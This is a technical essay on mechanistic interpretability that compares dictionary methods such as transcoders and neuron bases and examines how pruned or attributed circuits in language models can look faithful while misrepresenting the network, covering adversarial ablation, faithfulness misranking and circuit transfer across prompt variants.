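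One way to account for dictionary size is to count the bits needed to specify which units are active. Choosing 32 units out of $N$ takes $\log_2 \binom{N}{32}$ bits. This is about 341 bits for the 20,480 signed neurons in one of Gemma 3 4B's MLPs and about 458 bits, only about a third more, for a transcoder with 262,144 features. The transcoder's larger disadvantage is the work of interpreting about 240,000 more units.

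A larger dictionary may not add many reliable features either. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random seed. When they increased the size from about 32,000 features to one million, the number of features with a close match in the other run rose from 9,800 to 22,000, but those features' share of all activations fell from 29.6% to 13.7%. Most of the extra features were therefore specific to one training run.

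Whether the dictionary is worth training depends on how much it will be used. Ameisen and colleagues say that training a cross-layer transcoder takes a lot of compute up front but is worthwhile over many prompts, and note that per-layer transcoders or neurons can still be useful. Using neurons takes much less compute when studying one behaviour in one model.

### Jacobian SAEs and transcoders

Farnik and colleagues doubt that any of these conversions would work for Jacobian SAEs and transcoders, because the two methods give different information. A Jacobian SAE pair can show that an output feature came from three particular input features, while a transcoder can show that the MLP contains a computation related to some concept.

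With 32 active features in each dictionary, the Jacobian SAE pair has 64 nodes and up to 1,024 edges across the MLP. The transcoder has 32 nodes and no edges within the layer, because each feature both reads from the MLP's input and writes to its output. The transcoder's overall graph isn't necessarily simpler, since each feature can still depend on hundreds of earlier ones through edges between layers.

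Farnik and colleagues say that a meaningful numerical comparison would first need very general automated ways of judging explanations of MLP circuits. This seems right if the goal is a single score for which method explains an MLP better. Researchers could make a narrower comparison by choosing a task in advance, such as predicting the effect of removing an input feature, and measuring how much of each graph a person needs to do it.

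### What a fair comparison holds fixed

- **The network and the text.** Both methods should replace the same layers, and the scores should come from the same prompts.
- **The training signal.** If one method trains on the model's final output, even briefly, the other should too.
- **The test protocol.** Later parts should read the same kind of residual stream in both cases, and results under the other protocols should appear as well.
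- **The search.** Attribution and ablation should suit both kinds of unit, with more than one attribution method if the ranking might depend on it.
- **The unit of size.** Nodes, edges and active parameters should all be reported where possible, since the ranking can change between them.
- **The unexplained part.** Both methods should include their errors or both should leave them out.
- **The total cost.** Dictionary size and training compute belong next to L0, even if it is impossible to make them equal.

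## Testing whether a small graph is the one the network uses

Even in a fair comparison, a graph can score well by giving the right output for the wrong reason. The usual test of a circuit ablates everything outside it at once and checks the output. If the effects of the ablated parts cancel out, the output can stay the same even though those parts matter a great deal.

Suppose three parts of a network add 2, 5 and −5 to its preference for "her" over "his". The total is 2. A circuit that keeps only the part worth 2 gives the same total, so it looks perfectly faithful. But removing the part worth 5 from the full network leaves −3, which changes the answer to "his". Removing the part worth −5 instead leaves 7. On another prompt, the same three parts might add 2, 1 and −5. The network then prefers "his" by 2, while the circuit still predicts "her".

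Searching over many circuits makes such coincidences easy to find. If 30 parts each add between −1 and 1, there are about a billion possible circuits, and their totals fall within a range no more than 30 wide. A slice of that range 0.01 wide contains over 350,000 circuits on average. A search for the smallest circuit with the right total can return any of them, whether or not it reflects how the network works. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar argument to prove that, under mild assumptions, several circuits with little overlap can all reproduce the same behaviour.

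### A replication of the weight-sparse circuits

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, looked for this problem in the pruning method that Gao and colleagues used on weight-sparse transformers. Drori trained one dense and three sparse two-layer models on simple stories, then pruned them for three tasks:

- **Pronouns:** choose "he" or "she" to match a name, as in "when leo ran to the beach, he".
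- **Two names:** choose "him" or "her" to match the first name, as in "when rita was at the house, alex hugged her".
- **Punctuation:** end a sentence with a full stop or a question mark.

Drori mostly reproduced the main result. On the pronoun and two-name tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model at the same task loss. On the punctuation task, only two of the three did, and the difference in size was smaller. The circuits also looked easy to interpret. Drori then checked whether they reflected what the full models were doing.

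In one check, Drori pruned a model for a nonsense version of the pronoun task. After a sentence about a woman, the circuit had to predict "when", and after one about a man, "is". About 30 nodes were enough to bring the loss below 0.05, which corresponds to a typical probability of over 95% on the nonsense answer. The real pronoun task needed only about 10 nodes to reach a similar loss, which is somewhat reassuring. But if pruning can produce a behaviour that the network never learned, a small circuit with a low loss is weak evidence that the network uses that circuit. Drori also cites earlier work that got good results on image tasks just by masking networks with random weights.

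Some nodes changed their role after pruning. In one pruned two-name circuit, a node at the end of the sentence suppresses "him" depending on the gender of the first name. In the full model, the node's value at that position doesn't depend on the first name, so it can't have the same role. Another node responds to male names in the full model and to female names in the pruned one.

A pruned pronoun circuit also left out an important attention pattern. In the full model, an attention head attends from the last word to the name. The pruned circuit has no query or key nodes, so the same head attends equally to every position. The circuit still gets the right answer because its value nodes are strongly active only on names. It therefore doesn't show how the full model finds the name.

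The two-name task shows how this can lead to wrong predictions. Drori pruned using only sentences in which the two names had opposite genders. On these sentences, matching the first name's gender works as well as choosing the opposite of the second name's. The two rules disagree when both names have the same gender. The full model was right 89% of the time on opposite-gender sentences and 81% on same-gender ones, so it can't have relied on the second name alone.

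Of 100 pruning runs with different random seeds, 77 reached the target loss of 0.15. Many of these 77 circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender sentences. They had apparently learned to choose the pronoun whose gender is opposite to that of the second name. Other runs with the same settings produced circuits that handled these sentences well, and the two kinds of circuit could not be distinguished by their loss on the pruning data.

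### Choices that make circuits look smaller

The type of ablation affected circuit size. Zero ablation, which replaces values with zero, gave smaller circuits than mean ablation, which replaces them with averages, in all but one of Drori's comparisons, so Drori used zero ablation from then on. In hindsight, Drori thinks mean ablation may have given more faithful circuits, although the pronoun circuit would then have had about 100 nodes. A reader who had run similar experiments generally found that mean ablation gave smaller circuits, so the effect may depend on the models or tasks.

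The other detail was layer normalisation, which divides the residual stream by its overall size. Suppose the full network writes 5 units towards the right answer in a stream of size 10, while the pruned network writes 1 unit in a stream of size 2. After normalisation, both have a signal of 0.5, so the pruned network's output looks just as confident even though it has kept only a fifth of the original signal.

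Freezing the normalisation scales prevents this. Both networks then divide by 10, and the pruned network's signal falls to 0.1. When Drori froze the scales, circuits with the same task loss became much larger. They handled same-gender sentences better in a model with 3,072 residual-stream channels, but worse in one with 1,024, so freezing doesn't reliably make circuits faithful. Drori tuned the pruning settings only once for each model and task, so the difference between the two models might be due to luck in the tuning.

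Drori also tried measuring faithfulness by finding the 20 or so nodes whose ablation hurt the full model most and counting how many were in the circuit. Every circuit scored poorly, but many of the missing nodes had no clear meaning and may only have kept other activations in their normal range. A circuit could leave out such nodes and still capture the main computation, so Drori doubts that this is the right measure.

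Drori says that these results show a flaw in the pruning algorithm and are weak evidence about whether weight-sparse training is promising. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's tests of single weights, for example, are unaffected because they don't involve pruning. But the criticism does apply to the finding that sparse models have smaller circuits, which Drori suggests checking again with a better pruning method.

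The individual circuits that Gao and colleagues studied may be more reliable than Drori's. They replaced each removed part's activation with its average instead of zero, and they used their bracket-counting circuit to correctly predict a failure in the full model. A circuit with the wrong mechanism could have led to the same prediction by luck, but this seems less likely.

### Six subcomponents or 150

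In a comment on Drori's post, Bushnaq reported similar problems in graphs of parameter subcomponents, and suspected that they also affect recent work on neuron circuits, but hadn't checked. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* tests whether circuits are faithful and complete, but neither test removes only some of the parts outside the circuit, so the tests could miss parts whose effects cancel out.

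Bushnaq's proposed solution is adversarial ablation. The researcher chooses which nodes to keep, and an optimiser then searches for the set of other nodes whose removal raises the loss most. If the kept nodes include everything that matters, removing even that set should raise the loss only slightly.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq and colleagues tested this on the prompt "The princess lost her crown". After "lost", their four-layer language model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They started with the subcomponents that were active on this prompt, froze the weights, and searched for a smaller set that preserved this one prediction. One search removed all the other subcomponents together and found a graph of six. Another allowed random and adversarial partial removals and found a graph of 150. These are the probabilities that the two graphs give to "her":

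| Treatment of everything outside the graph | 6 subcomponents | 150 subcomponents |
|---|---:|---:|
| Remove all of it | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Remove random amounts | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Remove adversarially chosen amounts | Below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

The six subcomponents form two paths. One carries to the next word the information that "princess" is female, and the other detects the verb "lost" and makes a pronoun more likely. The subcomponents almost exactly match the strongest parts of the two main paths in the larger graph, and they still predict "her" when "lady" replaces "princess". But they don't suppress the parts of the network that would predict other words. The small graph therefore shows two paths that help produce "her", but it doesn't show that the rest of the network is unimportant.

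Random removal didn't reveal this problem. The six-subcomponent graph did slightly better with random removals than with everything else removed. Bushnaq and colleagues also searched with random removals but no adversary, and found a 14-subcomponent graph that gave "her" a probability below 0.0005 under adversarial removals.

The difference between six and 150 probably overstates how much the adversary adds to the size of the graph, because the penalty on graph size was about 11 times stronger, relative to the prediction loss, in the search that found the smaller graph. With a weaker penalty, that search might have found a larger graph that was also harder to attack. The attack in the table used only four optimisation steps, so a longer one could push the larger graph's probability below 0.443.

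Bushnaq and colleagues treat it as a warning sign when a pruned graph does better than the network. This can't be a reliable test here, since the 150-subcomponent graph gives "her" a probability of 1.000 when everything else is removed, compared with the network's 0.586. The graph probably exceeds the network because both searches rewarded a high probability for "her" instead of a match with the network's probability. KL divergence would reward matching the network's probabilities for all possible next words.

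Chen and colleagues found that the choice of loss also affects how much circuits vary. They pruned GPT-2 for the Mary and John task with different random seeds and compared the resulting circuits. With a loss based only on the right answer, the least similar pair shared 6% of the edges that appeared in either circuit. With KL divergence, the least similar pair shared 34%, but the average circuit grew from 320 edges to 499. Fewer circuits seem to score well when they have to match the whole prediction.

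Bushnaq and colleagues also pruned with an adversary for "The prince lost his crown". The resulting graph had 160 subcomponents, including 95 of the 150 in the princess graph, at the same positions. It kept the path from "lost" but not the one for "female". One would expect this if the graphs reflect real computation. The prince graph was also incomplete, since adversarial removal lowered the probability of "his" from 0.512 in the full model to 0.383.

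### Why any combination must be removable

Parts of a network count as causally unimportant only if removing any combination of them, not just all of them together, preserves the output. Bushnaq and colleagues justify this stricter requirement with an example in which a decomposition is just a lookup table.

For example, a network might have a single weight of 3, so that its output is $3x$, and two training inputs. We can make one part for each input, give both parts a weight of 3, and label each as important only on its own input. We then add a third part with a weight of −3, labeled as never important, so that the three parts sum to the original weight. On each input, keeping only the important part gives exactly the network's original output.

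This decomposition has an L0 of 1 and no error on the training inputs, but it explains nothing. In a larger network, each part could be any set of weights that happens to give the right output on its one input. We could build such parts without looking inside the network, and they wouldn't work on new inputs.

Removing all the unimportant parts together leaves the output unchanged, but removing only the −3 raises the total weight to 6 and doubles the output. The stricter requirement therefore rules this decomposition out.

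It also allows researchers to combine explanations of different inputs. Let $S_1$ be the parts that explain the output on input $x_1$, and $S_2$ the parts that explain it on $x_2$. If every unimportant part can be either present or absent, then

$$f(x_1 \mid S_1 \cup S_2) \approx f(x_1 \mid S_1), \qquad f(x_2 \mid S_1 \cup S_2) \approx f(x_2 \mid S_2)$$

where $f(x \mid S)$ is the network's output on $x$ when it uses only the parts in $S$. In the lookup table, combining the parts for the two inputs gives a weight of 6, which is wrong for both. Without this property, a collection of accurate explanations for single prompts might not add up to an accurate explanation of the network.

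*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) describes an older test, called completeness. For any set $K$ of parts in the circuit, removing $K$ from both the circuit and the full network should leave them with similar performance. If the network has a backup part that the circuit lacks, removing the main part will affect the circuit much more than the network. This test and adversarial ablation both involve too many combinations to check them all, so researchers have to sample or search.

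Removing parts one at a time can make parts the network uses look unnecessary. Chen and colleagues identified three edges in GPT-2 for the Mary and John task. Removing any one of them from the full network left its accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%.

Those three edges also form a circuit that gets 86.7% of prompts right with every other edge set to zero. They connect the input to the first MLP, the MLP to the value input of one attention head, and the head to the output. Nothing in the prompt reaches the head's queries or keys, so how much it attends to each position can't depend on the words. Its output can still depend on how many times each name appears, and the wrong name appears twice while the right one appears once. The circuit may therefore solve the task mainly by counting, without the attention patterns that the full network uses to pick out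 a name.

### How strong should the attack be?

Adversarial ablation can also reject a good circuit. A network with more circuits than neurons can't keep them completely separate, so circuits that aren't in use still add a little noise to the output. Suppose 50 of these unused circuits each add 0.1 and another 50 each add −0.1, so the total is zero. An adversary can remove just the negative contributions, which shifts the output by 5. That could change the answer even though none of these circuits does anything useful on this input.

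Bushnaq and colleagues solve this by making the adversary use the same removals for every input in a batch. Noise that is positive on one input may be negative on another, so one set of removals can't exploit it on every input. A systematic flaw, like the −3 in the lookup table, shows up on every input, so the adversary can still exploit it. The princess example had only one prompt, so they let the adversary choose removals only among subcomponents that had been active on that prompt, and they removed random amounts of the rest.

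Using the same removals for a whole batch of 128 passages of 512 tokens each, they measured how far an attack could move the decomposed model's predictions from the original model's.

| Attack steps | KL divergence |
|---:|---:|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

Guessing uniformly over the 50,277-token vocabulary would give a KL divergence of at most $\ln 50{,}277 \approx 10.8$. The predictions after 160 steps are much worse than that, even though the attack changes only what the decomposition treats as removable. Noise on individual inputs seems unlikely to explain this, since the same removals apply to more than 65,000 tokens.

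Bushnaq and colleagues found that when they trained the decomposition without an adversary, attacks could make the reconstruction worse than random. Adding an adversary to training helped, but they say the decomposition is still less robust than they would like and that much better results are probably possible.

They don't fully answer how much robustness is enough, but they suggest considering the ablations a researcher might really perform, such as removing a model's knowledge of biology. If those don't cause unexpected changes, a rare combination of ablations that does cause them may not matter. This standard is reasonable for editing a model, but too weak for claiming that the rest of the network plays no part in a behaviour.

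### When faithfulness prefers the worse circuit

The wrong circuit can also get the higher faithfulness score. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng et al., October 2026) compared pairs of equal-sized circuits to see whether the one with the higher score also behaved more like the full model.

They used 14 tasks that each had a reference circuit. Four came from earlier studies of ordinary language models:

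| Task | Size of reference circuit | Behavioural score |
|---|---:|---:|
| Choose the right name | 963 edges | 99.0% |
| Choose a later year | 235 edges | 99.7% |
| Complete a Python docstring | 24 edges | 34.0% |
| Complete an acronym | 8 attention heads | 87.7% |

The other ten came from InterpBench, a benchmark of small transformers with known circuits. Those circuits had 72 to 587 edges and behavioural scores between 97% and 100%.

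The behavioural score is the share of test prompts on which the circuit gives the same answer as the full model, even when that answer is wrong. For the year task, any valid later year counts as correct. Geng and colleagues always calculated this score with the parts of the model outside the circuit set to values from other prompts. They calculated faithfulness on separate prompts, using KL divergence and three kinds of ablation. A pair of circuits counts as misranked if the one with the better faithfulness score has the worse behavioural score.

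To test the score without involving a search method, they made new circuits by swapping parts of the reference circuit for parts outside it. They swapped anything from a single part to 75% of the circuit. For the four ordinary language-model tasks, this gave 50,535 pairs of edited circuits. Dividing their counts by this total gives:

| Ablation for faithfulness | Misranked pairs | Misranked by at least 5 points | Median gap among misranked pairs |
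|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Values from other prompts | 5.7% | 0.7% | 1.0 points |
| Average values | 15.5% | 5.9% | 3.0 points |
| Zero | 32.1% | 21.0% | 14.1 points |

The top row is the fairest test because both scores use the same kind of ablation. Most of its misrankings are small, and some may be due to chance. There were 100 test prompts, each with replacement values from three other prompts, so on most tasks a one-point gap is about three answers out of 300. The large gaps in the bottom row are harder to attribute to chance, but they partly reflect the difference between zero ablation and the ablation in the behavioural score, since a circuit that works well with zeros may not work well with values from other prompts.

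The results varied a lot between tasks. On the year task, the misranking rate was 4.4% when ablating with values from other prompts and 53.4% when ablating with zeros. In the pairs that zero ablation misranked, the preferred circuit scored 25.5 points lower on average than the other. On one InterpBench task, zero ablation ranked an edited circuit above the known one in 71.7% of comparisons, with an average loss of 61.3 points.

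Geng and colleagues then compared circuits from four search methods, running each method with 30 seeds per task. On the ordinary language models, with values from other prompts, the worse circuit got the better faithfulness score in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method. The average loss was only about one to two points, so the two circuits in a misranked pair were often similar. Changing the score didn't help much. Across the four methods, the misranking rate was 18.0% with KL divergence, 16.4% with logit difference and 17.6% with probability difference.

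The published circuits used as references weren't always the best ones. On the docstring task, three of the four search methods found circuits that matched the full model more often on average than the published circuit did. A method that scores well on this measure may therefore find a different circuit from the published one without necessarily being wrong.

To find out why misranking happens, Geng and colleagues restored some of the full model's original values outside the circuits in 100 misranked pairs. In 96 pairs, they found a restoration that reversed the ranking on both the prompts used to find it and new prompts. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of excluded connections was enough. They conclude that ablation can change the inputs to the kept parts in a way that makes the wrong circuit rank higher.

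This is good evidence that the surrounding values affect the ranking, but the search could try up to 50 restorations per pair, so the result would be stronger if the same search rarely reversed correct rankings. The restored values may contain information that the circuit couldn't compute by itself, so Geng and colleagues use restoration only to diagnose the problem, not as a new faithfulness score. They also note that a circuit can match the full model's answers without using the same mechanism.

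### Tests in order of cost

1. **Complement ablation** takes one extra run of the network per prompt. The researcher removes only the circuit and checks that the behaviour disappears. The circuits that Gao and colleagues found passed this test, and removing larger circuits did slightly more damage. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that circuits are rarely sparse, necessary and sufficient all at once. But even a circuit that meets all three conditions may not be the only one. Chen and colleagues found two circuits for the Mary and John task with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, of which they shared only 96. Both were 100% accurate, and removing either one reduced the network's accuracy to about 46%.

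2. **Nonsense tasks** take at least one extra pruning run. The researcher keeps the same prompts, search method and target loss but changes the answers to ones that the network would never give. If the nonsense circuit is about as small as the real one, the real circuit's size is little evidence that the network uses it. Several nonsense tasks are better than one, since some wrong answers may be easier to produce than others.

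3. **Held-out prompts** take little computation but some thought. More prompts of the same kind wouldn't have exposed the problem in Drori's two-name circuits. The researcher has to think of another rule that fits the pruning data, then write prompts on which the two rules disagree. It's also worth testing circuits from several seeds, because one of them may generalise well by luck.

4. **Partial and adversarial ablation** can take much more computation. Random partial removals need only a few extra runs, but the six-subcomponent princess graph passed that test easily. An adversarial test needs a forward and a backward pass for every attack step, and pruning a graph to withstand attacks means repeating this throughout the search. Researchers should report the number of steps and any limits on the adversary, since both can greatly change the result.

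Causal scrubbing is a related test that requires a detailed explanation of what each part does. The researcher replaces a part's value with its value on another input that the explanation treats as equivalent, then checks whether the behaviour persists. Drori thinks the test is promising but possibly too strict.

5. **Known circuits** require a network whose mechanism the researcher already knows, which may mean building or training one. This is the most direct test because it compares the mechanism as well as the output. It's how *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* found shortcuts that matched a toy model's behaviour. However, success on these networks may not carry over to ordinary language models. With values from other prompts, Geng and colleagues found that faithfulness misranked 8.7% of pairs from search methods on InterpBench and 18.0% on the ordinary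 models.

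## Checking whether a circuit's size holds for other inputs

Drori's pruned circuits that failed on same-gender sentences were small only for the sentences used to prune them. Any circuit size depends on a set of prompts, and the phrase "circuit size per task" doesn't specify which prompts count as the task or how the researcher combined them.

Suppose a task has 100 prompts, which all need the same 10 edges. To get the answer, each prompt also needs either a shortcut that works for no other prompt or a general route of 30 edges that works for all of them. The shortcut has five edges on half of the prompts and 15 on the rest. The same network then has all of these circuit sizes:

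| What the researcher counts | Edges |
|---|---:|
| Smallest circuit for one prompt | 15 or 25 |
| Average of those circuits | 20 |
| Union of those circuits | 1,010 |
| Edges in at least half of those circuits | 10 |
| Smallest single circuit that works on every prompt | 40 |

The union is about 25 times as big as the single circuit because it includes 100 shortcuts that the general route makes unnecessary. The 10 shared edges can't do the task at all. A single circuit that works on every prompt can't be smaller than the smallest circuit for any one of them. But most searches only require a good average score, so they can return a smaller circuit that fails on rare prompts.

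Gao and colleagues fit one circuit to all of a task's prompts, then take the geometric mean of circuit sizes over tasks. A study that first averaged over single prompts could get very different numbers from the same model.

### Moving a circuit to another version of its task

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* tests whether circuits of a fixed size still work when the prompts change. It covers four tasks in 32 variants. One task is indirect object identification, which means working out which named person receives something, as in the earlier sentences about Mary and John. Its variants include sentences that name the giver first, sentences with three names, and sentences about "Person X" and "Person Y". The procedure is:

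1. Rank the edges by attribution with integrated gradients on 600 prompts from one variant, and keep the top 5%. In GPT-2 Small, this is about 1,625 edges.
2. Give all other edges their values from a corrupted prompt, and calculate the normalised task score, based on logit differences, on 200 test prompts from a second variant.
3. Compare this with the score of the circuit found on the second variant itself.
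4. Count the transfer as a failure if the shortfall is larger than resampling the test prompts would explain.

The study compared 136 pairs of variants across three models. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit transferred to the other variant. Only one circuit transferred in 86 pairs, and neither did in seven. For indirect object identification, the counts were three, 14 and four. Some failures were large. In one task, the prompt lists eight objects in eight boxes and asks what is in one of them. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a circuit found on questions about the first box scored 0.27 on questions about the last box, while the circuit found on last-box questions scored 0.93 on them.

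These are some of the scores for indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small:

| Circuit found on | Tested on two names | Tested on letters | Tested on three names |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Two names, in either order | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Letters | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Three names | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| Two names, giver first | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.68 |

The study treats failure in both directions as its strongest evidence that two variants use different mechanisms. Names and letters failed this way in all three models. But the giver-first circuit in the last row has the same number of edges and does fairly well on both. On prompts with two or three names, it beats the circuits found on those prompts, so the shortfalls must partly reflect how well the search worked on each variant. The noise estimate doesn't cover this, because it resamples the test prompts without repeating the search.

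Edge overlap doesn't establish whether a circuit holds for other inputs either. Two circuits found on separate halves of the same variant shared 58% of the edges that appeared in either. The seven pairs that failed in both directions still shared 30% to 48%, far above the 2.6% for two random sets of edges of that size.

A circuit's size and score can also hide the fact that it covers two unrelated tasks. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the study found one circuit on addition, one on questions about boxes, and one on an equal mix of the two:

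| Circuit found on | Score on addition | Score on boxes |
|---|---:|---:|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Equal mix | 0.92 | 0.70 |

All three have the same number of edges, and 98% of the mixed circuit's edges also appear in at least one of the others. This doesn't happen with every search method. With plain attribution, the mixed circuit scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on boxes.

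The proposed remedy groups prompts with similar edge scores, then searches for one circuit per group. For the seven pairs that failed in both directions, grouping mostly separated the two variants. But only four pairs produced circuits that each clearly covered one variant, compared with two pairs when prompts were grouped at random. The researchers also had to supply the number of groups. Grouping is therefore useful for looking for mixed mechanisms, but it can't yet count them reliably.

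### Different edges, same computation

Two circuits can have few edges in common and still work on each other's prompts. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* studies this with a copying task. Each prompt contains six words, then ten unrelated words, then the first five words again, and the model has to predict the sixth. The words came from one of four frequency bands, from rare to common, or from a mixture of all four. ACDC searched five Pythia models for circuits, using three fresh samples of prompts for each of these five conditions, which gave 75 circuits.

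In the largest model, Pythia-1.4b, the circuits averaged 2,567 edges for the rarest words and 2,024 for the most common. Differences in size between word-frequency bands weren't statistically significant in any model after correction for multiple tests, though three samples per band give little power to detect them. The circuits varied much more in which edges they contained than in size. In Pythia-1.4b, only 21–27% of the edges found for a band appeared in all three of its circuits.

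The study still concludes that there is one mechanism, for several reasons:

- Edges found in only one condition helped the others almost as much. When the researchers added these edges to the edges common to all five conditions, accuracy on the other conditions rose by 81–97% as much as on the original one.
- Edges found in at least three of the five conditions were nearly enough. In models above 70 million parameters, they closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the edges common to all five and a full circuit.
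- Internal states were interchangeable. In those same models, replacing the residual stream at the last position with its value from a prompt in another band made the model predict that prompt's answer at least 94% of the time.

The same methods could also detect a real difference. The researchers trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or recall a memorised answer, depending on the first token. In six of these models, separate ablations confirmed that the two rules used different components, and edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

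This is good evidence for a shared mechanism, but the circuits don't work equally well. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits from the two rarer bands were 92.1% accurate on the two more common bands, slightly above the 90.7% average for those bands' own circuits. Circuits from the more common bands were 71.7% accurate on the rarer ones, where the bands' own circuits averaged 82.9%. A circuit found on common words may therefore be too small for rare ones, even if both use the same mechanism. This pattern didn't hold on subject–verb agreement, where circuits for rarer words weren't consistently larger and the transfer advantage reversed in four of the five models.

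### What a random edge set can rule out

Each of the 75 copying circuits outperformed 100 random edge sets of its own size, which rules out that any set of roughly 2,000 edges would work as well. But the random edges didn't have to connect to one another, so most sets probably lacked a complete path for copying. A harder test would compare each circuit with connected random sets that have a similar mix of attention and MLP edges.

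A sample of 100 random sets will also usually miss any type of circuit that makes up far less than 1% of the possibilities. The repeated searches found other working circuits, although none of the random sets matched them. Beating random sets is therefore evidence that the search found a useful circuit, but not that this circuit is the only useful one or the smallest.

### Consistent circuits and specific circuits

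A researcher can find a separate circuit for each prompt and keep the parts that recur. Li and Subramani did this in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) for six tasks and five models, with 1,000 prompts per task. They kept the highest-scoring 10% of nodes for each prompt, then built a consensus circuit from the nodes kept for at least half of the prompts. Reuse is the average share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the consensus circuit.

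A consensus circuit's specificity is the drop in accuracy on its task when the circuit is set to zero, minus the average drop on the same task when the other five tasks' circuits are ablated. A difference near zero means that ablating the task's own circuit reduces accuracy about as much as ablating another task's circuit does on average.

| Nodes | Attribution method | Median reuse | Specificity gap |
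|---|---|---:|---:|
| Attention heads and whole MLPs | Integrated gradients | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Attention heads and whole MLPs | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | Integrated gradients | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits made of heads and MLPs are consistent between prompts but hardly specific to the task. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of which were whole MLPs. Neuron circuits are much more task-specific but vary greatly between prompts. In preliminary tests on Gemma-2-2B, SAE features were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent.

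When reuse is low, a circuit's size depends heavily on whether it is measured per prompt or per task. In a model with 229,376 neurons, each prompt's circuit has about 22,900. A reuse of 3.9% means that, on average, about 900 of these belong to the consensus circuit. Each consensus neuron appears in the circuits for at least half of the prompts, so the consensus circuit has at most about 1,800 neurons. A researcher could therefore report 22,900 neurons per prompt or at most about 1,800 per task from the same data. Raising the threshold from half of the prompts to 85% leaves almost no neurons in the consensus circuit.

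Some of this inconsistency may come from the fixed 10% limit. A prompt might need far fewer than 22,900 neurons, in which case neurons with weak or noisy scores fill the remaining places. But reuse was also much lower for neurons than for heads and MLPs at the other limits Li and Subramani tried, from 1% to 30%, so the limit probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

To check whether the consensus circuits mattered more than random nodes, they also ablated a random set of nodes from outside the circuit, with the same number and types of nodes. Removing the circuit did more damage on most tasks, but there were exceptions. For example, removing the neuron circuit for indirect object identification left accuracy on that task unchanged, so a set of nodes can recur consistently without being necessary for the task.

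### One circuit per prompt

Wu and Barez argue for explaining a single prompt rather than a set of prompts. Someone who wants to know why a model gave a particular answer to a medical question needs an explanation of that answer, and there may be no natural set of similar prompts to average over. Their query circuits consist of edges in the original model, so the method needs no transcoder. They score these circuits with their bounded version of the normalised task score, described earlier.

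Circuits for single prompts are hard to find. On indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small, 1,000-edge circuits found for single prompts recovered less than 50% of the model's performance on average, while one circuit of the same size for the whole task recovered about 65% across the dataset. The two averages aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that the single-prompt search missed better circuits. The whole-task circuit is also a possible circuit for each prompt, so a perfect search would find a 1,000-edge circuit that does at least as well on every prompt.

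Wu and Barez blame noisy gradients and interactions between edges for attribution's poor results on single prompts. Averaging over many prompts dilutes an edge's occasional high score, but with one prompt there is nothing to average. On astronomy questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, choosing edges by attribution in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct beat choosing them at random only once the circuit had about 100,000 edges, or 26% of the total.

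A circuit found on a paraphrase sometimes worked better on the original prompt than the circuit found on the prompt itself. This led to Best-of-N sampling, which keeps the best of several candidate circuits. On average, circuits chosen this way recovered about 60% of performance on an MMLU question with 1.3% of the edges, or about 5,000 edges in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct.

The resulting circuit is much smaller, but choosing the best of several candidates makes a chance match more likely, especially since each circuit only has to reproduce one result. Testing the chosen circuit on new paraphrases would help, because a circuit that describes how the model answers the question should usually still work when the wording changes.

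### Choosing and reporting a size

A circuit found on one prompt is useful for investigating a single decision, but it gives little reason to expect the same parts on the next prompt. The average size of such circuits estimates how much someone has to read for a typical prompt. It doesn't give the size of a single circuit that explains the task, and it can hide a few very large circuits.

A union keeps rare mechanisms, but it also keeps every search's mistakes and tends to grow as the researcher adds prompts. A consensus circuit removes many of those mistakes, but it may remove alternative mechanisms that the task needs. Its accuracy depends heavily on how many conditions an edge must appear in to be kept. In Pythia-1.4b, the edges common to all five conditions recovered only 14% of a full circuit's accuracy on the copying task, while the edges common to at least three recovered nearly all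 of it.

A single circuit fitted to many prompts is usually the best choice for a claim about a behaviour, because a researcher can test the same circuit on new prompts. The main risks are that it combines several mechanisms or fails on uncommon prompts. Reporting the share of prompts on which it fails, as well as the average score, would reveal those failures.

A circuit's size should be reported with the set of prompts, the rule for combining them and the results on other variants. For the GPT-2 example above, a useful description could read, "One circuit of about 1,625 edges was found by attribution on 600 two-name prompts. Its normalised task score was 0.73 on new prompts of the same kind, 0.56 with letters and 0.42 with three names." It would be even better to add the spread over repeated searches, the scores of random edge sets and how the researcher drew those sets.

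These scores show how much worse a circuit of fixed size performs on other variants, but not how many more edges it would need. To measure that, the researcher also has to set a target score and find the smallest circuit that reaches it on each variant and on all of them together.
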